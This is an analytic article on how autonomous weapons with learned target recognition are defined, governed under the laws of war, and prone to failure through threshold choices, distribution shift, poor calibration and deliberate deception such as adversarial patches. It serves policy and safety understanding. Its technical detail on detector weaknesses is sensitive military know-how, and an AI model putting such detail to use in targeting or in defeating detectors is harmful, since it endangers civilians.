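# Governance of autonomous weapons that use learned targeting

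## What an autonomous weapon is and which rules of war apply to it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". Some such weapons existed before either name, including antipersonnel mines and the defences warships use against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Engineers wrote the rules these older weapons use to recognise a target, such as a certain weight on a pressure plate. A growing number of weapons now rely on models trained on examples, usually images. States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have yet to agree whether the existing law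 of armed conflict is enough.

### Definition by function

Most governments and organisations define these weapons by what they do after activation, however simple the technology. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems" (2023), covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means using force against it. The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the change makes little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

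The 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, used slightly different words, describing weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC (2026) now prefers "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", which is almost the same as the American text. The new wording also makes clear that somebody always switches the weapon on and that human intervention ends only after that.

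The two definitions still differ in emphasis, and the ICRC's focuses on what triggers the strike. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and software compares the measurement with a "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the advocacy group Article 36, describes the profile as the conditions that must hold before the system uses force. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples, and points out that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The user therefore does not know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

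Under the American text, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous only if it attacks nothing but individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator picked beforehand. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model is not. So an officer who sends a munition into a valley to destroy whatever tanks of that model it finds there has launched an autonomous weapon, even though he chose the valley and the type of tank.

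Ordinary homing missiles fall outside both definitions, for slightly different reasons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The U.S. Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on what the crew does, and events in battle can put it in doubt. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The department's directive doesn't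 settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The American directive does not apply to mines, although they fit the wording of its definition well enough.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this functional approach the "standard view" and argue that it is too broad. Read literally, it covers combat dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and feeds them propaganda. It also excludes a broken autonomous weapon, which cannot select anything. They add "machine-based" and "if properly functioning" to the definition, and suggest further qualifiers for particular purposes. They are more critical of definitions that require more of the machine. The British Ministry of Defence formerly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable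 of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A rule using that definition would have covered almost no weapons. The description of LAWS that government experts negotiated in 2026 takes the functional approach.

### Autonomy and learning

A weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the particular target. Its recognition is learned if its software uses examples, rather than rules written by engineers, to learn to tell a target from everything else. Public debate tends to combine these two properties under the heading of "AI weapons", and four cases show why they should be kept separate.

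| Weapon | What settles the particular target | Autonomous? | Learned recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Whoever or whatever sets off the fuse | Yes, though Directive 3000.09 does not govern mines | No |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | A radar signal that matches a stored profile | Yes | Not needed; fixed rules can do the matching |
| Drone with a trained image recogniser | The model, or an operator who marks the target first | Only if no person picks the target | Yes |
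| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | No | Not needed; some have software that highlights objects for the pilot |

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it. The Israeli Harpy has attacked radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A weapon can find a radar by its emissions, without anything we would now call AI.

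The third row is the difficult one because the same drone can be autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. Suppose an operator marks a tank on the screen, the radio link fails, and a trained model keeps the drone on course until impact. This is terminal guidance, in which the recognition is learned but the weapon is not autonomous. If the operator instead sends the drone to search a stretch of road for vehicles and attack what it finds, the weapon is autonomous, even if the code is the same.

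Real attacks can be even harder to classify. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Operators reportedly steered the drone towards the station, and software on board then appears to have picked out a specific object there, probably propane tanks. Whether a person or the software chose the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks, and neither definition gives much help in deciding that.

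The word "learning" can also cause confusion about when a model learns. A model may learn before deployment and then stay fixed, or it may keep changing during use. Some scholars include the ability to change in the field in their definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test a weapon that alters its own program after the tests, so it would almost certainly fail the legal review that states must give new weapons. Such a definition settles in advance the debated question of whether autonomous weapons can be lawful.

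Whether a weapon is autonomous and whether its targeting is learned are separate questions, and the distinction affects which weapons a rule covers. A ban on weapons that use AI would not cover mines or the Harpy. Rules for autonomous weapons alone would not cover a trained tracker that follows a marked tank, even if it switches to the wrong vehicle in the last seconds. An autonomous weapon with learned targeting creates a problem that neither property creates alone, because no person confirms the target and no one can tell from a list of rules what the weapon will treat as a target.

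### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human control of a weapon by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after activation. A warship's missile defence usually has a human on the loop, because sailors watch the system and can stop it but do not approve each shot.

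The phrases are useful but can mislead. As Outlook India notes, they are not agreed legal categories, and writers match them to official terms in different ways. Just Security equates "on the loop" with the Pentagon's "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", while *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats on-the-loop weapons as semi-autonomous. That is a consequential mistake under the American directive, which classifies a supervised weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous, whatever controls its supervisor has.

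A weapon can also be autonomous even if a person can switch it off. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a certain area. A commander turns it on and can turn it off, but in between the gun selects and engages targets by itself. With the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, both built to stop incoming projectiles, a supervisor can in theory intervene but can hardly keep pace with the machine. Soldiers may also keep close control of a weapon that could operate with less supervision. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Such labels therefore depend at least as much on how a weapon is used as on the weapon itself.

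Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person who decides whether to attack, fall outside the definition because that person still selects the target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the Israeli military uses, relying largely on what journalists have learned from Israeli intelligence staff. Lavender gives individual people a risk score based on data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike.

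Human approval can be a mere formality, however. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and the way a screen presents a recommendation can sway the decision further. If the officer approves a target without checking it, a false match in the database can kill just as a false match in a drone's camera can. The legal distinction between the two kinds of system is fairly clear, but their dangers are harder to separate. Wood and colleagues even suggest that autonomous weapons are less likely than decision-support systems to let people leave to software a judgement they are supposed to make themselves.

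### The rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, as the CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019. It has special rules for mines but none written for other autonomous weapons. The ICRC stresses that the law's duties fall on people. Software may measure and match, but commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they are accountable for that judgement. Critics fear a gap in accountability, because a machine has no guilty mind and it may seem unfair to blame a soldier for what he could not foresee. The usual reply is that whoever chose to launch the weapon can be held responsible.

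Distinction, one of the four rules that matter most, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or their property. A target profile based on a vehicle's outline would fit both an army lorry, which is a lawful target, and a lorry of the same make carrying flour to market, which is not. The laws of war also forbid weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit.

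Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In an AFP interview published in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, described a loitering munition diving onto a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. Gisel raised this as a problem of distinction, but it is also one of proportionality, because the munition detects the radar's signal but nothing about the people underneath.

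The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A fence that keeps villagers out of an automatic gun's field of fire is one such precaution. Finally, no one may attack a person who is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. A soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands after the weapon is activated but before it fires. Gisel worries that the weapon may miss the surrender and fire anyway.

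Each of these rules calls for a judgement about particular people and things at a particular moment. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement in advance, based on a general profile. How much this matters depends on where the weapon is used and what it is used against. Gisel considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with recognisable signatures. The ICRC acknowledges that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and almost always with an operator supervising. Mines are the exception. But the ICRC also sees these practices weakening as armies invest in AI, swarms, and mobile weapons that search for a wider range of targets.

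Governments and campaigners disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC would ban those that have unpredictable effects and those that target people, and put strict limits on all others. Anews (2026) reports that 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026. Other governments argue that existing IHL is adequate, and major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, have opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A third option is non-binding guidance, like the guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019. Such guidance is easier to agree on and to revise as the technology changes, but it is also easier to ignore during a war.

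## How a learned targeting system selects a target

Armed forces select targets in stages, and an autonomous weapon carries out only the last few. Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, describes NATO's procedure in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Political leaders decide which kinds of target planners may consider. Staff then collect candidates, check the intelligence on each, ask whether it is a lawful military objective, and rank those that pass. Just before the attack, the attacking unit must confirm that what it has found is the target on the list. When a target appears unexpectedly, officers apply the same tests faster and in less detail. A weapon carries far less information than a headquarters has, so Sari expects it to do little more than the final matching. People choose a category, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon looks for members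 of it.

With learned targeting, a trained model does that matching. People still make choices at every step, many of them long before anyone launches the weapon.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Human choice fixed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Recorded images or signals | Examples with a class name attached | Which classes exist and what belongs in each |
| Training | Labelled examples | A model | Which examples to use and which errors to penalise most |
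| Detection and classification | New sensor data | Objects, each with a location, a class and a score | Which sensor to use and which classes count as targets |
| Tracking | Detections from successive moments | A track: detections joined together as one object | How long a match must last, and when to drop a lost object |
| Confidence threshold | Objects with scores | Objects the system treats as targets | The lowest acceptable score |
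| Mission limits | Those objects, with place and time | Objects inside the limits | Area, duration, target types and number of strikes |
| Decision to engage | An object that has passed every filter | An attack, a request for approval, or nothing | Whether a person must approve |
| Terminal guidance | A chosen target and live sensor data | Steering until impact | Whether the weapon may continue, switch or break off if it loses the target |

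### From labelled images to a track

A model can only draw the distinctions that its labels contain. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models trained on civilian pictures found people and vehicles in footage from military test sites in France and Norway. To make the comparison possible, the team, from European research institutes and defence companies, merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", which also included ambulances in one of the training collections. They put every human being in the class "person". These classes were sensible for a test, but a weapon using them could not tell a tank from an ambulance, however accurate its model was. Even on this simple task, the models performed poorly on small objects seen from the air, and the team concluded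 that training on relevant data is still crucial.

During training, software runs the model on a labelled image, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. Engineers then test the model on labelled images that they held back. The size of the collection is a limited guide to how much a model can learn from it. The software of one South Korean anti-tank missile reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at normal film or computer frame rates. They doubt that this is enough for a weapon likely to kill people, though they accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care. Variety matters more than hours, since a model would learn much more from 800,000 different scenes than from a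 long recording of one firing range.

The choice of training examples can also build in bias. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2024) identifies three main sources of bias in military AI: society, the processing of data and development of algorithms, and the way people use the system. Bias can cause the system to misidentify people. If most men wearing a certain style of dress in the training images are labelled "fighter", a model may learn to identify fighters by their dress instead of by whether they carry a rifle.

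On a mission, the model marks objects in each new image and gives each one a class and a score, usually between 0 and 1. People decide how closely the marked area must fit the object for a detection to count as correct. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with drones that look for people in infrared images, a detection that visibly falls on a tiny person may still count as an error under a yes-or-no test. Training the model against that test makes it less confident in such correct detections.

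Tracking software joins detections over time. Developers often require several matches in a row before they trust a track, which removes errors caused by a passing shadow or a flicker in the sensor. It does little to remove persistent errors, because a grain lorry that resembles a missile launcher will probably resemble one in every frame. Tracks can also break or merge. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated tracking several drones by radio and found that two drones shared one detection in about 74% of intervals. Identity labels also broke up, so confidence built up under one label did not carry over to the next. The percentage is specific to that radio set-up and does not apply to cameras. But the same problem arises when a vehicle disappears behind a building and a similar one comes out, and any check made on the first vehicle is not valid for the second.

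### The accuracy measures

Four measures describe how well such a system separates targets from everything else:

- **True positive rate** = targets detected ÷ all targets present
- **False positive rate** = non-targets wrongly detected ÷ all non-targets present
- **Precision** = targets detected ÷ all detections, right and wrong
- **Calibration** = how closely scores match results. With perfect calibration, the share of correct detections among those with score *s* is *s*, so detections that score 0.8 are right eight times in ten.

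Developers cannot assume that a detector's confidence scores are calibrated. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of models that find plants from a written description, reports that the same object can score 0.78 under one description and 0.15 under another. Neither score can be treated as the probability that the detection is correct. A detector built for a fixed list of military vehicles does not have this weakness, but its scores still have no definite meaning until someone has compared them with how often its detections are correct.

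The confidence threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A higher threshold produces fewer false detections but more missed targets, so a detector's true and false positive rates depend on the threshold. Precision also depends on how common targets are among the objects the detector encounters.

Suppose a weapon's sensors pass over 1,000 objects along a road, of which 10 are military targets. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) At a fairly low threshold, the detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average it makes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct detections and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false ones. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is therefore 9.5 ÷ 29.3, or about 32%, even though it handles 98% of non-targets correctly. With a stricter threshold, it finds 80% of targets and flags 0.1% of everything else, which gives 8 correct detections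 and about 1 false one. Precision rises to about 89%, but the detector now misses 2 of the 10 targets.

| Objects and threshold | Correct detections | False detections | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military among 1,000, looser threshold | 9.5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 10 military among 1,000, stricter threshold | 8 | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| 500 military among 1,000, looser threshold | 475 | 10 | 25 | 98% |
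| 10 military among 100, looser threshold | 9.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 84% |

In the third row, half of the objects are military, as may be the case on a test range full of tanks, and the looser threshold gives 98% precision. A developer could honestly report that figure from the range, but with the same weapon at the same setting, two out of three objects selected on the road would not be military. Scores calibrated on the range would likewise be much too high on the road.

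### The threshold as a policy choice

In the example, moving from the looser to the stricter threshold finds 1.5 fewer targets and avoids nearly 19 false detections. Someone who prefers the looser threshold therefore accepts about 12 or 13 extra false detections for each extra target found. Some false detections will be rocks, wrecks or decoys, but on a road used mainly by civilians, many will be cars with people inside. For a given detector in a given place, the threshold determines how much risk civilians bear and how many targets the attacker misses.

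When scores are calibrated, the choice of threshold implies a value judgement. A user whose system attacks whenever the score exceeds *t* is in effect treating a wrongful strike as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed target. The two errors count equally at a threshold of 0.5, but a wrongful strike counts nine times as much at 0.9 and 99 times as much at 0.99. The laws of war do not specify such a number, but they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, as the ICRC points out, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. A threshold of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with that presumption.

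No single threshold suits every use. A warship's crew facing a missile over open sea will reasonably want a low one, because an undetected missile could sink the ship and there is little else in the air to hit. A higher threshold makes more sense in a town, where a missed target is less dangerous and there is much else to hit. Weapons developers also cannot simply copy civilian practice. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering the threshold of a self-driving car when the camera image is poor, so that the car is less likely to miss a pedestrian. In a weapon that targets vehicles, the same adjustment would produce more false targets when the sensor's images are worst. It would make sense only for a separate detector that finds civilians and calls off the attack.

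These judgements are easy to overlook because the threshold looks like a technical setting. An engineer may set it years before the weapon is used, to find a required share of targets, and the officer who launches the weapon may never learn what it implies for the road that day. The officer also can't assume that the threshold will always work the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, for car detectors, a threshold tuned on familiar data doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

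### Mission limits, engagement and the last seconds

Commanders can also reduce false detections by restricting how they use the weapon. The ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use a weapon, for instance only where there are no civilians. Such limits change which objects the detector encounters. In the last row of the table, a commander has confined the weapon to an area that contains all 10 military objects but only 90 others. At the looser threshold, precision rises from 32% to 84%, and the weapon misses no more targets than before. This only works if the commander knows where the targets are and civilians stay away. The longer the weapon is active, the less certain it is that civilians will stay away, which is the main reason to limit time as well as area. The ICRC (2026) has also recommended that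 any future treaty restrict these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships, whose status rarely changes between launch and strike.

Once an object has passed every filter, the system follows a rule that people set in advance. Depending on the rule, it attacks, asks an operator or holds fire. The software does not separately assess whether the attack is a good idea.

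Lawyers disagree about when the user must have checked the target. In the ICRC's view, every strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user must judge in advance all the strikes that could follow wherever and whenever the weapon is active. Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object attacked. Nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon finds it, so nobody can fulfil the duty completely at activation. The two views have much the same practical result for warships at sea, where checking the category comes close to checking each member, but different results for lorries on a road. The disagreement also affects proportionality, because a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only once it is clear that the target is military. If Sari is right, some of the legal assessment is still unfinished when a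 weapon is launched to search for lorries, and either a person with a live link or the matching software would have to complete it.

Terminal guidance is the last stage. Wood and colleagues distinguish two capabilities that manufacturers sell as "last mile" autonomy. In the first, the weapon makes the final selection itself, within narrow limits that people have set. In the second, software takes over when jamming cuts the link to the operator, so that the mission can continue. If the operator had already marked a vehicle, the base-rate problem mostly disappears, because a person has picked one object out of the thousand. The result then depends on whether the tracker stays on that object and what it does after losing track. If the weapon is allowed to switch to the next best match, it is selecting targets again without human supervision.

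### What recognition cannot supply

Even a perfect detector would only report that something looks like a member of a class, but whether a target is lawful often depends on facts that no sensor measures. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected from attack if he means to sell them for his own profit. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and loses that protection while he does so, even though the images would be identical. Similarly, a house or a bridge is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, which may depend on its location, its use or its intended use.

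Surrender has no agreed sign. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may move much like one about to shoulder it, and a wounded soldier may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently. Developers could train a model to recognise the clearest cases, such as raised hands, and hold fire when it detects them. This would spare some people. The ICRC warns that using weapons without this ability against people could, in some circumstances, amount to denying quarter, the war crime of leaving no survivors. But people who do not raise their hands may also be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC adds that a person's status can change rapidly, so even a correct classification may soon be out of date.

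The sensor image does not show the military advantage of destroying a target, which depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank that guards the only bridge may be worth a great deal on the eve of a crossing, but almost nothing once the crew has abandoned it. A programmer could give each type of target a fixed value, but it would be out of date as soon as the plan changed. Without a current value for the advantage, nobody can say whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

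### Could machines distinguish better than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who are often exhausted, angry or terrified. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." He expected machines to do a better job than humans. The argument is quite strong when put in terms of the threshold. A soldier who hesitates may die, so under fire he shoots on weak evidence. A machine has no life to protect, so its commander can set a strict threshold and let it wait for better evidence.

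*Warfare* adds survey evidence that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine that records what it does might make such killings harder to hide. But Johnson's remark was a prediction, and the survey measured willingness to report harm, not whether soldiers or machines are better at telling civilians from combatants.

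There are several replies. *Warfare* itself mentions hacking, bias and software bugs. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistake wherever they meet the same scene, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake is his own. And although a machine can use a strict threshold, a commander who badly wants targets destroyed can lower it. Perhaps the best reply is that a drone pilot far from the front is also in little danger and can also wait, so fear doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones. The argument therefore supports keeping people out of danger more clearly than it supports removing them from the decision.

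To settle much of this with evidence, researchers would have to give soldiers in the field, remote operators and autonomous systems the same scenes, with targets as rare as they are in the place of intended use, and compare false positive rates at the same true positive rate. They would also need to test an operator assisted by the same model, since that is usually the realistic alternative to full autonomy. The scenes would have to include surrendering and wounded people, civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, and an enemy who is trying to deceive the sensors. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to see no errors on about 3,000 independent non-targets. Investigations of real strikes would then have to confirm the results. Existing records help very little with the comparison because armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against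 missiles and radars, while soldiers deal with crowds.

A machine could plausibly be better than a frightened soldier at recognising a type of vehicle. The case for the machine is much weaker when the task is to recognise surrender or participation in hostilities, because the difficulty is in interpreting the evidence.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

All of these measurements are valid only if the weapon used in battle is the same as the one engineers tested. If the model is frozen, its software stays the same and gives the same output for the same input, but it may still behave unexpectedly in an unfamiliar scene. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2021), stresses that the data an autonomous system collects in the field must match the data its developers used.

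A model that learns in use might get better at following vehicles that swerve, for example, or might start to treat a new kind of vehicle as a target after a few misleading encounters. After either change, the error rates measured in testing are those of an earlier version of the weapon. The ICRC worries most about changes after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then use force in circumstances its user did not foresee.

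Many models will probably be frozen during each mission but updated between missions. A post in the *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, discusses a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise them, and the attacking side responds with a software update. Retraining the model to recognise tanks covered in tyres may restore the true positive rate, but it may also lead the model to classify a farm trailer loaded with tyres as a target. Each update can therefore also change the false positive rate, and engineers in a hurry to find the tanks may not measure it again.

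## How target recognition fails, and what tests and legal reviews can show

A recognition model can be almost perfect on the images its developers held back for testing and still fail on ground that looks slightly different. The usual cause is distribution shift, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes as a difference between the data a model receives after deployment and the data used to train it. A new season, a longer range or an unfamiliar kind of street may be enough. Other failures begin in training, when a model learns the wrong cue or the training data leaves out objects it will later have to classify. An enemy may also cause failures deliberately. Engineers can measure some of these weaknesses before a state fields a weapon, and the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires depends heavily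 on their findings.

### How far accuracy falls

In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained a detector on US Army infrared footage of four vehicles in a desert: a T-72 tank, a second armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. The training footage was shot from 1 to 2.5 km away. On other images from those distances, the detector scored 99.6 in mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding objects, naming them correctly and raising few false alarms. At 3 km, half a kilometre beyond its training range, it scored 37.7. About three in ten of its T-72 detections at 3 km were wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at the training distances. The test used similar numbers of images of each vehicle, so the share of wrong tank detections would probably be higher on a road with few tanks.

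The ordinary model the team started from scored 99.4 at the familiar distances, almost the same as the improved model, but only about 27 at 3 km. A buyer who compared the two on familiar images would have seen no real difference. *SULAND v2* (2026), which compares landmine detectors, reports that even the ranking of the models changed on unfamiliar data.

Camouflage also greatly reduces detection accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then found 303 camouflaged images of seven of these types. On those seven types, the detector scored 86.6 mAP without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Most of the camouflaged images were close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, and the detector's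 main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Recognition from the air is usually harder. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) cites older work in which a standard detector performed half as well on drone images as on ordinary photographs.

The third experiment used synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and works at night and in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle using images of them on sandstone and bare soil. The network identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in new images from those two scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

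| Experiment | Training conditions | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues | Infrared, four vehicles, 1–2.5 km | 3 km | 99.6 mAP | 37.7 mAP |
| Stein and colleagues | Photographs of military vehicles without camouflage | Foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP |
| Shaya | Radar, 40 civilian vehicle types, two simple scenes | Three cluttered scenes | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |

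The rows use different measures and tasks, so they cannot be compared to find which kind of change is worst. They also do not give error rates for weapons in service, whose makers may have far more data than these researchers had.

### Learning the wrong cue

Part of the explanation is that a model learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, which may have little to do with the target. Shaya also worked with MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge, and retrained the network. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

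The ground evidently differed from one vehicle to the next in a way the network could detect. Nobody outside the original project can say exactly how, because the details of the collection are not public. Researchers have known about this weakness of MSTAR since 2004. A network given only the vehicles scored 98.5%, so the vehicles contain enough information to identify them, but a network can score well without that information.

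The background can become misleading in a new place. When Shaya removed it from the images of the 40 civilian types, accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy in familiar scenes was 94.7% with the background removed, so the background explains only a small part of the fall. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and one of the two training scenes contained only 11 of the 40 types.

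Larger or more specialised models do not necessarily solve the problem. Shaya tested a model that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It also scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but it still scored 79.2% with the vehicles blanked out, so it could get even more from the background. In the unfamiliar scenes it scored 16.8%. *SULAND v2* likewise reports that larger models did not consistently keep their accuracy better on new data.

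### Gaps in the data and unreliable confidence

Training collections always have gaps, and a model may misidentify targets that fall within them. Shaya simulated a library of radar images in which 30 vehicle types appeared at two viewing angles and the other 10 at only one. At the second angle, 45° away, the network recognised the 10 incomplete types just 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 complete types. It did better, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from that angle. The network seems to have learned to associate the second angle with only the 30 complete types.

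The experiment used only civilian vehicles, but it suggests how biased data could endanger civilians. Developers of a weapon will naturally collect many images of enemy tanks from every direction and fewer of farm machinery. If the same effect occurred, the weapon would be more likely to label a harvester seen from an unusual angle as a tank. Users might not notice the problem, because the network in the experiment still classified the complete types fairly well at that angle, with 68.6% accuracy.

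Shaya calls such errors "confident" but does not report the network's confidence scores. Other work gives good reason to distrust those scores. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), researchers have found that deep-network detectors are poorly calibrated even on familiar kinds of data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that after a shift a detector may become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's class and size. A threshold of 0.9 is meant to let through at most one wrong detection in ten at that score. If only 60% of detections that score 0.9 are correct in the new conditions, the weapon accepts four wrong detections in ten at the same setting.

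Engineers often summarise calibration in a single number, the expected calibration error. They group detections by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of correct detections, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) applied this measure to driving images and found that confidence became less reliable in bad weather. The detector with the largest error belonged to the DETR family. Liezenga and colleagues found DETR models among the most accurate on their military footage, so high accuracy does not guarantee reliable scores. The measure can also hide poor calibration among high scores, the only ones a weapon acts on, because detectors produce many detections with scores near zero, which can dominate the average.

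Some recognition failures cause a weapon to miss targets rather than attack the wrong ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study in which a driving detector, moved to an unfamiliar set of road scenes, mostly failed by missing objects. A weapon that failed only in this way would waste munitions but spare bystanders. Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector missed nearly four in ten tanks at 3 km, but it also raised false alarms. Recalibration can improve a detector's confidence scores but doesn't restore lost accuracy, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that it is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions. If a recalibrated detector can no longer recognise much, it will give low scores and the weapon will hold fire, which may tempt a commander to lower the score threshold for firing.

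### Deliberate deception

An enemy has good reason to cause such failures. The laws of war permit camouflage and decoys but forbid soldiers to pretend to be civilians in order to kill. Deception can hide a real target from a learned system, draw fire onto a worthless object or make one class of object look like another. Researchers study printed patterns that disrupt a detector. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) argues that the weaknesses of aerial detectors matter for security as well as accuracy.

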